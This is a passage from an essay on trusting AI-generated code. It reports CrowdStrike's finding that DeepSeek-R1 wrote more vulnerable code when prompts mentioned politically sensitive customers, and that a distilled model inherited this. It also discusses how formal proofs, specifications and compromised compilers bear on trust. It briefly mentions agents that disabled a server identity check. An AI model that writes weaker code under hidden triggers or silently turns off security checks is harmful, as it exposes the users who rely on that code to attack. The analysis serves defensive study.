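A model can also write vulnerable code more often when a prompt includes certain irrelevant details, as if someone had planted the flaw, though probably nobody did. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, on 50 coding tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer, all irrelevant to the tasks. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without these descriptions and 27.2% when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

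That one comparison is weaker than it looks. Each description had 250 responses, and if the baseline did too, the gap is a little over two standard errors. In 121 comparisons, one or two gaps of that size would be expected by chance. The significant increases CrowdStrike found for several related subjects, including Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, are more convincing. CrowdStrike sells security products and used an AI judge to rate the code, though the judge agreed with a human on 91% of a sample.

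CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause but thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. Training on political rules may have taught the model negative associations with these subjects, which affected its code. Whatever the cause, a company that tests a model without mentioning its real customers could underestimate how often the model writes vulnerable code for them.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had built by training a Llama model on R1's answers. It showed largely the same biases, often more strongly. This resembles the common ancestor Wheeler worried about, because a model trained on another's answers can pick up its flaws even if the two started out separately.

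### What a proof can exclude

De Moura's argument about malicious authors also applies here. A proof rules out a forbidden behavior whether the author planted it or introduced it by mistake. If the shop proves that its gateway never approves a refund without a valid signature, then G contains no unsigned requests, and a fraudster can't find one by searching, however closely his model resembles the author.

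This works only if the specification states the right property. Suppose the gateway downloads its list of trusted public keys from the shop's server, and a model has turned off the check that confirms the server's identity, as the contaminated agents did. The download still works, so the program satisfies a specification that only requires it to return the server's answer. But a fraudster who intercepts the connection can send his own public key, and the verified signature check will then accept his signatures. To prevent this, the specification would have to require the identity check too, but someone who can influence both the specification and the code can leave that requirement out.

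Thompson's argument also applies to the tools a proof depends on. A compromised compiler could alter the gateway after the proof is complete, or alter the proof checker so that it accepts a false proof. Wheeler accepts a formal proof as a reason to trust a compiler, but only with evidence that the proof covers the program that actually runs.

A second, separately written proof checker is more like Wheeler's second compiler than a second AI model is, because both checkers accept or reject the same proof. But a compromised compiler used to build both checkers could make them give the same wrong answer, so their builders should use unrelated compilers.

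The shop is too small to run such tests itself. Wheeler suggests that organizations with the necessary skills run them and publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each binary that passes. The shop could then check its own copy against the published hash in a few seconds.
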